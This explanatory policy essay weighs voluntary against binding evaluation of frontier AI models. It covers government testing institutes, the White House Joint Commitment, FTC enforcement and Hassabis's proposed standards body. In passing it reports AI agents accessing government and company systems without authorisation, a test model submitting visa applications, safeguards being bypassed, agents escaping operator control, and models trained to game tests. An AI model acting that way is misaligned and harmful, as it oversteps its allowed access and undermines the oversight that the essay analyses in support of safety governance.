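# Voluntary and binding evaluation of frontier AI: whether industry proposals are enough

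## What AI evaluation is and what makes it voluntary or binding

AI evaluation is the structured testing of an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The dispute over voluntary and binding evaluation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their developers. These frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best.

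Developers test their own models and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its practices, and they may be firms, non-profits or government institutes. The main argument for using them is that the developer has a conflict of interest, because it has a financial interest in the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders bring expertise and approaches a company may lack, and warns that it remains very hard to build a test that reliably measures what the tester wants to know.

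### What evaluators examine

The first kind of evaluation measures capabilities, meaning what a model can do if someone asks it in the right way. To test hacking skills, evaluators hide a piece of text (a "flag") in a target computer system and see whether the model can break in and find it. For chemistry, the company Scale AI worked with the US government's testing centre to build DualChem, a set of 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or bad ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best of roughly 30 frontier models answered about 67% correctly.

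Evaluators can separately test a model's behaviour, meaning what it does while carrying out a task. This matters more now that many models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. If testers check only that the booking exists, they will miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way.

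Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers use to try to prevent misuse. Evaluators attack them and record which attacks succeed. DualChem also found a weakness in safeguards, in that models often identified a question's dangerous use but answered anyway.

Everything described so far concerns a model. An audit is a broader outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. Testing a model cannot show whether the company guards its files against theft, whether managers overruled the safety team, or whether the version on sale is the one that was tested. An auditor needs records and staff interviews to find that out. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any paying user, assessments were one-off, and outsiders depended on the companies'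 goodwill. The researchers rank audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice on the lowest. Only at the highest level, which is not yet technically feasible, could an auditor rule out that the company was materially deceiving it.

### A pre-release evaluation, step by step

Two government bodies do much of the outside testing that goes beyond public access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began building its team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. In the United States, the Commerce Secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence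 (CAISSI), in keeping with an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

The US center for AI safety had an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a November 2026 Associated Press story in La Nación.

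Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in two months and has an agreement with one of these institutes. The developer first gives the institute access to the model, usually through a connection to the developer's servers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions that developers also frequently give government testers models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets the testers measure the capabilities available to an attacker who gets past the model's refusals.

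*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published before it was renamed, describes three tiers of testing that the institute was aiming for. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, specialists spend another week or two testing the model by hand, looking for new ways to draw out its abilities or defeat its safeguards. A big jump in capability calls for several more weeks, with full teams of experts attacking the model and perhaps a study in which people attempt a task with and without its help. A model that needs all three tiers would take a month or more to test, so the models that most need testing are also the ones whose tests are most likely to run past the planned launch date.

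At any tier, a high score is firmer evidence than a low one, because evaluators cannot be sure they have found everything a model can do, even after trying different prompts, extra tools and additional training.

The tester sends its report to the developer and, if it is a public body, also informs the government. The public may see a paragraph about the test in the system card. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards often leave out the methods and sometimes do not name the evaluators.

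Finally, under the present agreements, the developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the launch, restrict who gets the model, or launch as planned. British and American testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the testers could not certify that a system was safe, at least when the AI Security Institute wrote about its early lessons, because it considered the science too young to give that assurance with confidence.

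### Five questions behind "voluntary or binding"

An evaluation scheme can be voluntary in some respects and binding in others, though people speak of whole schemes as one or the other. At least five questions need separate answers: whether the developer must take part, whether anyone must publish the results, whether the model must pass, who may stop a release, and what happens to a developer that refuses.

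Most people use "voluntary" to mean that developers can choose whether to take part in testing. Whether the rules and results of the tests are published is a separate question, because a law could require every developer to submit to tests without telling the public anything about them. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A month later the text was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

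Requiring a model to pass an evaluation means setting a threshold in advance, such as the amount of help with a biological weapon that would bar the model from release. The British institute was still working on such capability thresholds when it described its methods. Until they exist, testers can describe a model's capabilities but have no agreed basis for failing it.

The heads of the leading AI companies disagree about who should be able to stop a release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power from the start to block a model, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body whose reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of market access. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum led by the United States.

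The question about refusal is easy to forget, but its answer can override the answers to the others. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation, a White House task force declared that AI companies must report and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, which relays a report by Axios, that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. In the ordinary legal sense, a rule is binding if an authority can enforce it by a fine, an order or exclusion from the market. By that standard, an obligation with no consequence attached is closer to a strongly worded request than to a binding rule.

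### From a company's own tests to a duty to pass

With those questions in hand it is possible to put schemes in rough order of how much they demand.

A company's own tests bind it least, because it chooses what to test and how to respond to the results. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models is a fairly good example of such testing, because Anthropic let the non-profit evaluator METR review it. A public pledge is more binding. AI companies signed one at the White House on 29 September 2026, the Joint Commitment on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

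An agreement with a government tester is more definite because the company has a named counterpart and a model to hand over. CAISI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which MeriTalk reported date from August 2024. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

A duty to be tested legally requires developers to submit a model for evaluation but does not require a particular result. The nearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them but does not require a licence before release. A duty to pass goes further and forbids the release or use of a model that fails. The familiar examples come from other industries. American drug makers have needed approval before sale since shortly after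 1937, when a medicine called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people. Aircraft certification began with a 1926 law that industry leaders had championed.

| Scheme | Must the developer take part? | Must the model pass? | Who can stop a release? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own tests | No | Only by the company's own rules | The company | Nothing |
| Public pledge | It has promised to | Only if the pledge covers it | The company | Criticism |
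| Agreement with a government tester | While the agreement lasts | No | The company | Loss of the arrangement, and criticism |
| Duty to be tested | Yes | No | The company, once testing is done | A legal penalty |
| Duty to pass | Yes | Yes | The authority | A penalty or exclusion from the market |

Real schemes vary more than the table shows. The table has no column for publication because results may be published or withheld in every row. For example, a company may publish all its own results, and a regulator may keep a failed test secret. A government can also apply pressure without a statute, for instance by refusing to buy from a company that doesn't take part.

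### Training, internal deployment and public release

The stage at which an evaluation scheme applies to a model may matter as much as the scheme's legal force. Most proposals apply at public release. This is sensible in one respect, because a launch is hard to hide and an authority can tell whether a company has obeyed.

But a model can do harm before it is released. Anthropic told the State Department in October 2026 that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 of them in August. Officials processed none of the applications and the department's systems were not compromised, so the damage was slight, but a check on the day of launch would have come too late to prevent it. A company may also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever doing so, which is known as internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers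 might keep certain dangerous systems entirely in-house, and even the strictest duty to pass an evaluation at release would never apply to those systems.

Controls could start earlier, during training. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that US agencies issued in autumn 2026 for agents that escape their operators' controls while companies are training or evaluating them. The practices include shutting the behaviour down, confirming containment before work resumes and notifying the government. A binding version would be harder to enforce than a rule about launches, because outsiders cannot easily see what happens during a training run, and a partly trained model may not yet show the abilities that worry people.

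Models also need testing after release, because new tools, further training and tricks that users discover can change what a model does. The AI Security Institute suggested repeating tests when such changes occur.

### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Whether industry proposals are enough depends on what one compares them with, and people in this debate use at least three comparisons.

The easiest standard for an evaluation scheme to meet is being better than no scheme at all. CAISI's agreements seem to meet it, since testers have found problems and developers have fixed them. Even a scheme that gets problems fixed could fail this standard if it made people complacent or took the place of something stronger that would otherwise have come.

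Whether a scheme is adequate to the risk is much harder to judge. That requires estimating how much harm a frontier model could do and how far the scheme would reduce it, and neither estimate is settled. Someone who thinks the danger is mainly fraud and buggy code may be satisfied with a good pledge. If the danger is a biological weapon or a system that escapes control, an agency with ten million dollars and no power to stop a launch looks inadequate.

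"Enough" can also mean as good as the available alternative. The fair comparison is with the law that a legislature would actually pass and the agency that would actually enforce it, including its budget, its delays and its trouble hiring people who understand the models. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and keep enough expertise, and favour private auditors under public oversight.

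Much of the dispute comes from mixing these three comparisons. A company that calls its proposal a real step forward and a critic who calls it nowhere near enough may agree on every fact about it, because the company is comparing it with having no scheme and the critic is comparing it with the risk. Neither comparison settles whether a law is needed. A law may still be necessary even if a voluntary scheme is better than nothing. And if the scheme falls short of the risk, critics still have to show that a binding one would do better, since immature tests and a shortage of experts would limit both.

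## The case for voluntary evaluation

Most defenders of voluntary evaluation rely on more than AI companies' word. Some argue that a public promise is enough because existing law can punish a company that breaks it. Others, including Demis Hassabis, want testing to start as voluntary and become a legal requirement once the tests work. Anyone who relies on promises has to show that current law can enforce them, while Hassabis and his supporters have to show that the voluntary stage would end.

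### What the companies promised at the White House

The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026 is a one-page document that the press usually called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists people who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft.

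The signatories made four undertakings, in wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces:

1. Each company will run "robust internal controls" during training and deployment. These monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
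2. Each company will "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and to fix whatever does not.
3. It will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses from outside whether the controls work.
4. It will give an independent committee of its board of directors the job of overseeing all this, receiving the reports and making sure that problems get fixed.

The pledge's controls cover training as well as deployment, so they apply before release, a period most testing proposals leave out. The pledge also addresses the behaviour that alarmed people that summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems.

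The rest of the page is less specific. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and they wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Among the questions they left open, according to the National Law Review, are who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods the auditor should use, whether anyone outside the company sees the audit report and what the board committee must do when the auditor finds something serious. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No agency supervises the arrangement, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

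CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House announced dates for some of these commitments after officials met the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. The dates are an improvement because it is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But an auditor may start a month before the minimum standards are in place and have little to audit against except the company's own idea of "robust", and the standards themselves will be internal.

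### The Cato Institute's argument

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has made a careful case for the Joint Commitment. It calls the document a "valuable building block", which is weaker than calling it sufficient, but anyone who believes that promises and existing law are enough would naturally start with its reasoning.

Cato argues that regulators who write rules before any harm has occurred tend to write too many, which can damage innovation. The Joint Commitment provides for checks before harm occurs without that drawback, because no statute prescribes how a company must build its controls. Each company picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence. The company has to show that its way of managing risk is sound, and a technically skilled outsider examines the claim. Because the promise is public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could step in if a company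 broke it, which in Cato's view gives the government "enough teeth to punish bad actors".

Cato argues that audits would also help in court. If a model caused harm, they would help a judge tell a reckless company from one that followed the best practice of the time but still missed the danger. This is one of the better points in the argument because it does not depend on the FTC acting. A company that overrode its auditor's warning would have left a written record that plaintiffs could use.

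The National Law Review adds that a general requirement to have effective controls and independent testing may age much better than a rule about how to build a model. That is plausible, but it supports general requirements over detailed ones, and a legislature can write general requirements into law.

The Cato Institute acknowledges the gaps. A new developer could decline to sign and would then have no obligations. Courts might eventually treat the four undertakings as the industry's standard of care and hold non-signatories to them, but only after litigation, which would take time. Smaller companies had no part in writing rules that may one day govern them. Nobody has said who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action.

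Cato is most troubled by how little the document limits the government. It asks whether a company that breaks the Joint Commitment would face a fine or another ban like the one in June 2026, when, according to TechCentral, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models worldwide overnight and spent about two weeks negotiating their return. A vague promise can leave the public with too little protection and also make it hard for the company to know what the government may do to it.

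A signatory of the Joint Commitment may still believe that it is not enough. In November Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is the signatory closest to Cato's position. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Meta's view that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body governing them all.

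### How a broken promise could become a legal case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects US consumers from dishonest business practices. The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the agency has long treated a company's broken public promise as deception. To win such a case, it has to show that the company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and important enough to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

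In the best-known example, Facebook told users that they could keep their information private and then, according to the FTC, repeatedly let others access it. Facebook settled in 2011 by accepting an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had violated the order.

If a signatory of the Joint Commitment told its customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, and no auditor had ever done so, the FTC would have a fairly clear false statement to work with. It would also be awkward for the company to argue that its customers didn't care about the claim. The signatories wrote that every company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", and Zuckerberg posted that the commitments should give people more confidence in what each lab is building.

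In a deception case, the FTC can enforce only what the company promised. None of the companies promised to publish an audit or to hold back a model that fails one. They promised to fix problems that come to light but did not say how soon, so a company that launched a model first and fixed it later might not have broken its promise. A claim that something is "robust" is also hard to disprove. A company can also publicly withdraw from a voluntary scheme, and its conduct after that does not contradict the promise it withdrew. Because deception cases depend on promises, a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less. The FTC has a separate power to act against unfair practices even where a company made no promise, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.

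Enforcement is slow as well. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this sort. It must first obtain an order, and can seek penalties only if the company violates it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty came eight years after its settlement. Enforcement this slow may be tolerable for privacy settings, but it is poorly suited to models that could cause irreversible harm within months of release.

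The FTC had already opened an inquiry into AI developers when the companies signed the Joint Commitment, so the inquiry cannot have started as an attempt to enforce it. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the inquiry was industry-wide and covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks. The argument from existing law depends on the agency taking an interest in these companies, and the inquiry is evidence that it does. But we don't yet know whether breaking a safety pledge would lead to a penalty.

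### Hassabis's plan, step by step

Hassabis's July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a more alarming situation than Cato does. He thinks that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably a few years away, and that a commercial and geopolitical race is pushing the technology ahead of anyone's understanding of it. He proposes a US standards body that would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers, who fund it, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

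To decide which models count as frontier, the body would first choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score), set a threshold on them, and update both as models improve. A company whose model clears the threshold would become a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it lets people download the model. Developers whose models fall below the threshold, including most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, secure their computer systems, vet key staff and fund safety research.

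A Frontier Lab would then share each new model with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum. Even 30 days would be tight for a model that needs full testing, which the British AI Security Institute described as taking a month or more. Trump had used the same figure a month earlier in Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for government access up to 30 days before release, as De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

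During those days, the reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields. With agents, they could look for attempts to get around safety guardrails and signs of deception. They would also check for good practice, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and written reasoning that a human can follow. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security is at stake. After release, the company would work with the body to fix any critical weaknesses found.

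At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the companies, revise them perhaps every quarter, and drop any that had become too easy for models. Later it would build its own held-out tests, which developers would not have seen. Without these, a developer can train a model to do well on the tests, on purpose or by accident, without making it any safer. A reader who commented on Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* compared this to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. The same reader noted that a secret and changing test can look unaccountable, or even corrupt, to outsiders.

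Industry would provide most of the money because, Hassabis says, the body needs a great deal of computing power and must attract world-class technical people. In his essay, he proposes a board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives. He went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, describing a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), alongside members from industry and government.

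The last steps are the strictest. Once the assessment protocol has been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass it before its developer could deploy the model in the United States. Requiring a pass goes further than the European Union's AI Act. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. Hassabis hopes other countries would base shared standards on the American scheme.

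The voluntary stage depends on companies choosing to take part, and Hassabis expects prestige to persuade them. He told Axios that being a Frontier Lab would be a "prestige kind of asset". That might well attract a company that sells to banks and governments, but it seems less likely to attract a developer that regards testing in Washington as an obstacle. TechCentral observed that Hassabis does not explain how a US body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI to submit their models. The later requirement to pass would help, since it would cover any foreign company that wanted American customers, but as Kahn points out, it would not cover a model that a foreign state built for its own military.

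### Why begin with a voluntary stage

The best reason to keep evaluation voluntary is probably that the tests are not ready, since evaluators still lack an agreed pass mark for most of the dangers that worry people. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the officially voluntary federal testing programme of June 2026 had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody knew the requirements for a licence, including the officials who ran it. He expected them to refuse every request for a general release until a standard existed.

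Ball's example supports part of Hassabis's case, because it shows why the standard should come before the penalty. However, the problem in June was coercion without a published standard, and a law that set one out would fix that just as well as a voluntary body would.

Speed is another argument for voluntary evaluation. Hassabis wanted the body to be running within months, and no legislature can revise a statute every quarter. But Congress could require companies to submit their models and leave the content of the tests to a technical body. The National Law Review suggests that something close to this could grow out of the Joint Commitment. Speed is therefore a stronger argument for letting experts write the tests than for letting companies decline to take them.

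The government has trouble finding those experts. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, hired a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within days, according to Hyperdimensional. Kahn reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. For much of the crisis over Anthropic's models, the rest of the staff were reportedly under orders to stop work. A body that can pay industry salaries and does not depend on an administration's changing preferences would have an advantage in hiring experts.

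The plan may have gained momentum because it was politically feasible. The Trump administration had said repeatedly that it did not want to license AI models. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Kahn thought that an industry-funded body that started out voluntary was the kind of idea most likely to win Trump's approval. He doubted that FINRA was the best model but concluded that such a body might be the closest thing to regulation the country would get under this administration.

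One argument for starting with voluntary evaluation is that Congress could learn from it before legislating. If the body runs its tests for a year or two while nothing legal depends on them, it can find out which tests predict trouble and which ones developers can game, and Congress can then write a better law. However, a voluntary scheme lets companies withhold their most worrying models, which testers would learn the most from, and Congress would learn little if the body kept its results private.

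The companies also want predictability. Hassabis told Axios that the treatment of Anthropic's models had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Developers would rather have a known protocol, with an orderly process for repairing flaws after release, than an order that arrives on a Friday night. But a standards body would not remove the export-control powers that Lutnick used, as TechCentral noted, so a determined administration could still bypass it.

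### "Effective and robust"

The plan depends on formalisation, which Hassabis writes "could quickly follow" once the protocol is "shown to be effective and robust". He does not set a date, commit anyone to formalising the protocol, or say who would decide that it has met this standard.

The body's own board could decide, although the companies that fund the body would have an interest in the answer. A federal supervisor could also decide, if there were one. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But Congress wrote that authority for securities markets, and extending it to AI models might require new legislation. The decision would then rest with Congress, which has no obligation to act.

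The lack of a standard of proof is just as much of a problem. An effective test should presumably predict whether a model will cause serious harm, but such harms will hopefully be too rare to check many predictions against. Hassabis also wants the tests to change about every quarter, so a reluctant company could say after each change that the protocol has not yet proved itself. The voluntary stage could last for years even if everyone acts in good faith, because honest scientists who dislike overclaiming could also hesitate to say that the tests work.

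In fairness to Hassabis, a fixed date also has a risk. If the deadline arrived before the tests were reliable, the law would block safe models and allow dangerous ones. A plan could guard against this by setting a date on which the duty to pass takes effect unless a named official postpones it and publishes the reasons. Delay would then require a justification, whereas under the essay's wording the duty is delayed until someone acts.

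Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs the science at the AI safety non-profit LawZero, raised this weakness. According to Kahn, Bengio understood the pragmatic argument for a voluntary start but insisted on a "clear and precise roadmap" for making the scheme compulsory. He also asked for independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards. His objection leaves most of Hassabis's design intact, since he accepts that testing may start voluntarily but wants to know who will end that stage and when.

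Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the AI industry for years, was much warmer. He had been calling for "preflight" testing of widely deployed models since he testified to the Senate in 2023. He called the FINRA model "excellent" and Hassabis's essay "brave", and he quoted the sentence about an effective and robust protocol without objecting to it. But his praise was conditional, because he wants testing to be transparent, independent and ideally mandatory. His endorsement carries some weight because he is a critic of the industry, but he was endorsing the eventual goal at least as much as the voluntary first step. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was cooler. He called the proposal "the least you could do", though he meant this "as high praise".

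Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the first stage would produce standards. TechCentral quotes his view that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He points to the international bodies that set rules for banks and against money laundering, which he thinks worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. Hassabis could answer that his scheme ends with a heavy penalty, exclusion from the US market, but the strength of that answer depends on the roadmap that Bengio asked for.

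### From a federal body to an industry one

The plan quickly won support. Nadella endorsed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division. So did Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". Elon Musk was more guarded, calling it "certainly a good starting point for discussions". Kahn was struck that David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, who generally opposes regulating technology, also saw merit in it. Amodei agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency.

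The government at first seemed ready to take part. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for such a body under SEC oversight and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The effort then stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

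The three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called publicly on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the discussions to Hassabis's July essay. OpenAI confirmed the work on the record on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

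In 李's account, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Certification would close one of the gaps in the Joint Commitment, which requires an independent auditor without saying who qualifies. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would share the work with CAISI, whose resources some members thought inadequate. The group did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to face evaluation in the first round. Stan (2026) added in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

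The people being considered to lead it included Krishnan, the former adviser who had ruled out an FDA for AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

SAFA would keep the July plan's industry funding and technical focus, but it has lost the federal partner, which widens the gap in Hassabis's essay. A private body can show that its protocol works and recommend making it law, but it cannot keep a model off the US market. Somebody in government would have to do that, and by the autumn nobody there had agreed to. The plan's main selling point had been its political feasibility, but the administration would not adopt even the version with a voluntary start.

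Responsibility could still return to government. According to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*, Trump chose Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in October to lead a White House task force that has 120 days to recommend what the government's responsibilities for AI should be. Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020, so he at least knows how a government oversees a body of this type.

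Companies meanwhile kept making voluntary commitments elsewhere. On 9 November, seven of them, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text supporting independent assessments at a meeting convened by the French president. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a launch for SAFA, which Hassabis had wanted operating before the end of the year.

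## The argument that the proposal is "the least you could do"

In July 2026, when a federal agency still seemed likely to back Hassabis's plan, Mowshowitz wrote that the plan was short on detail but good as far as it went. He said it would definitely improve matters on the margin and was far better than doing nothing. But he said it would not solve the problem, because Hassabis's own statements implied more danger and urgency than the plan reflected.

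"The least you could do" is an ambiguous compliment. It may mean that any responsible frontier developer owes the public at least its support for outside testing. On that reading, Mowshowitz was praising Hassabis and criticising the company heads who will not go as far. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, claimed everyone at the frontier already agreed that third parties should test AI systems. The agreement was more limited than that suggests, since Meta accepted an external auditor in the Joint Commitment but opposes any body with authority over all the companies.

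People more often use "the least you could do" as a reproach. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window and pays for the glass has done the least he could do, and gets little thanks for it. Hassabis helped to build the technology he is worried about and was running one of the companies in the race when he wrote his essay, so one could fairly expect more from him than from a bystander. But a critic who uses the phrase this way has to show that Hassabis could have offered something better.

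The phrase also works as a warning that people may mistake a minimum for a solution. The rest of Mowshowitz's post supports this reading best, because he wanted the standards body to exist but repeatedly said that more would have to follow.

### The premises

Mowshowitz did not set out his reasoning formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Hassabis believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is probably a few years away and that the stakes are unprecedented.
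2. A response should match the stakes that its author asserts.
3. His plan starts out voluntary, deals with models that companies mean to release, and has no binding international agreement behind it.
4. So the plan is a minimum.

The argument is based on Hassabis's own account of the danger, so it is hard for him to dismiss but less likely to persuade people who reject that account. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, thinks that AI is like other software and that existing laws and incentives are fine. He could agree that the plan doesn't fit Hassabis's beliefs and still see no reason for anything stronger.

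Hassabis claims the stakes are enormous. He expects AI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. The economics writer Noah Smith worked out what this could mean if taken literally. American living standards rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1970, so they would have to rise fiftyfold in ten years, or about 48% a year.

Hassabis mentions cyberattacks, nuclear and biological threats, and the difficulty of keeping control of systems that improve themselves, but he does not say how bad the worst outcome might be, writing only that "even the experts disagree". Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, complained that this glossed over what the experts disagree about. In his account, it is whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%.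 Some researchers put the risk much lower than that, but the argument doesn't depend on the high figure. If "total catastrophe" means that everyone dies, a 5% chance of it amounts to more than 400 million expected deaths.

The timing makes the mismatch worse. Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months, or by January 2028, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber abilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones. Even if the standards body had opened by the end of 2026, as he hoped, it would have had about a year to prove its tests and turn them into a legal requirement. A later requirement could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

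### A FINRA without an SEC

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, thought a body like FINRA would be better than nothing but not a great model for AI. He saw a heightened risk that the industry would capture it, and he did not consider it a substitute for full government action. Mowshowitz agreed and wrote that a FINRA still needs an SEC, but that this was no reason not to create one.

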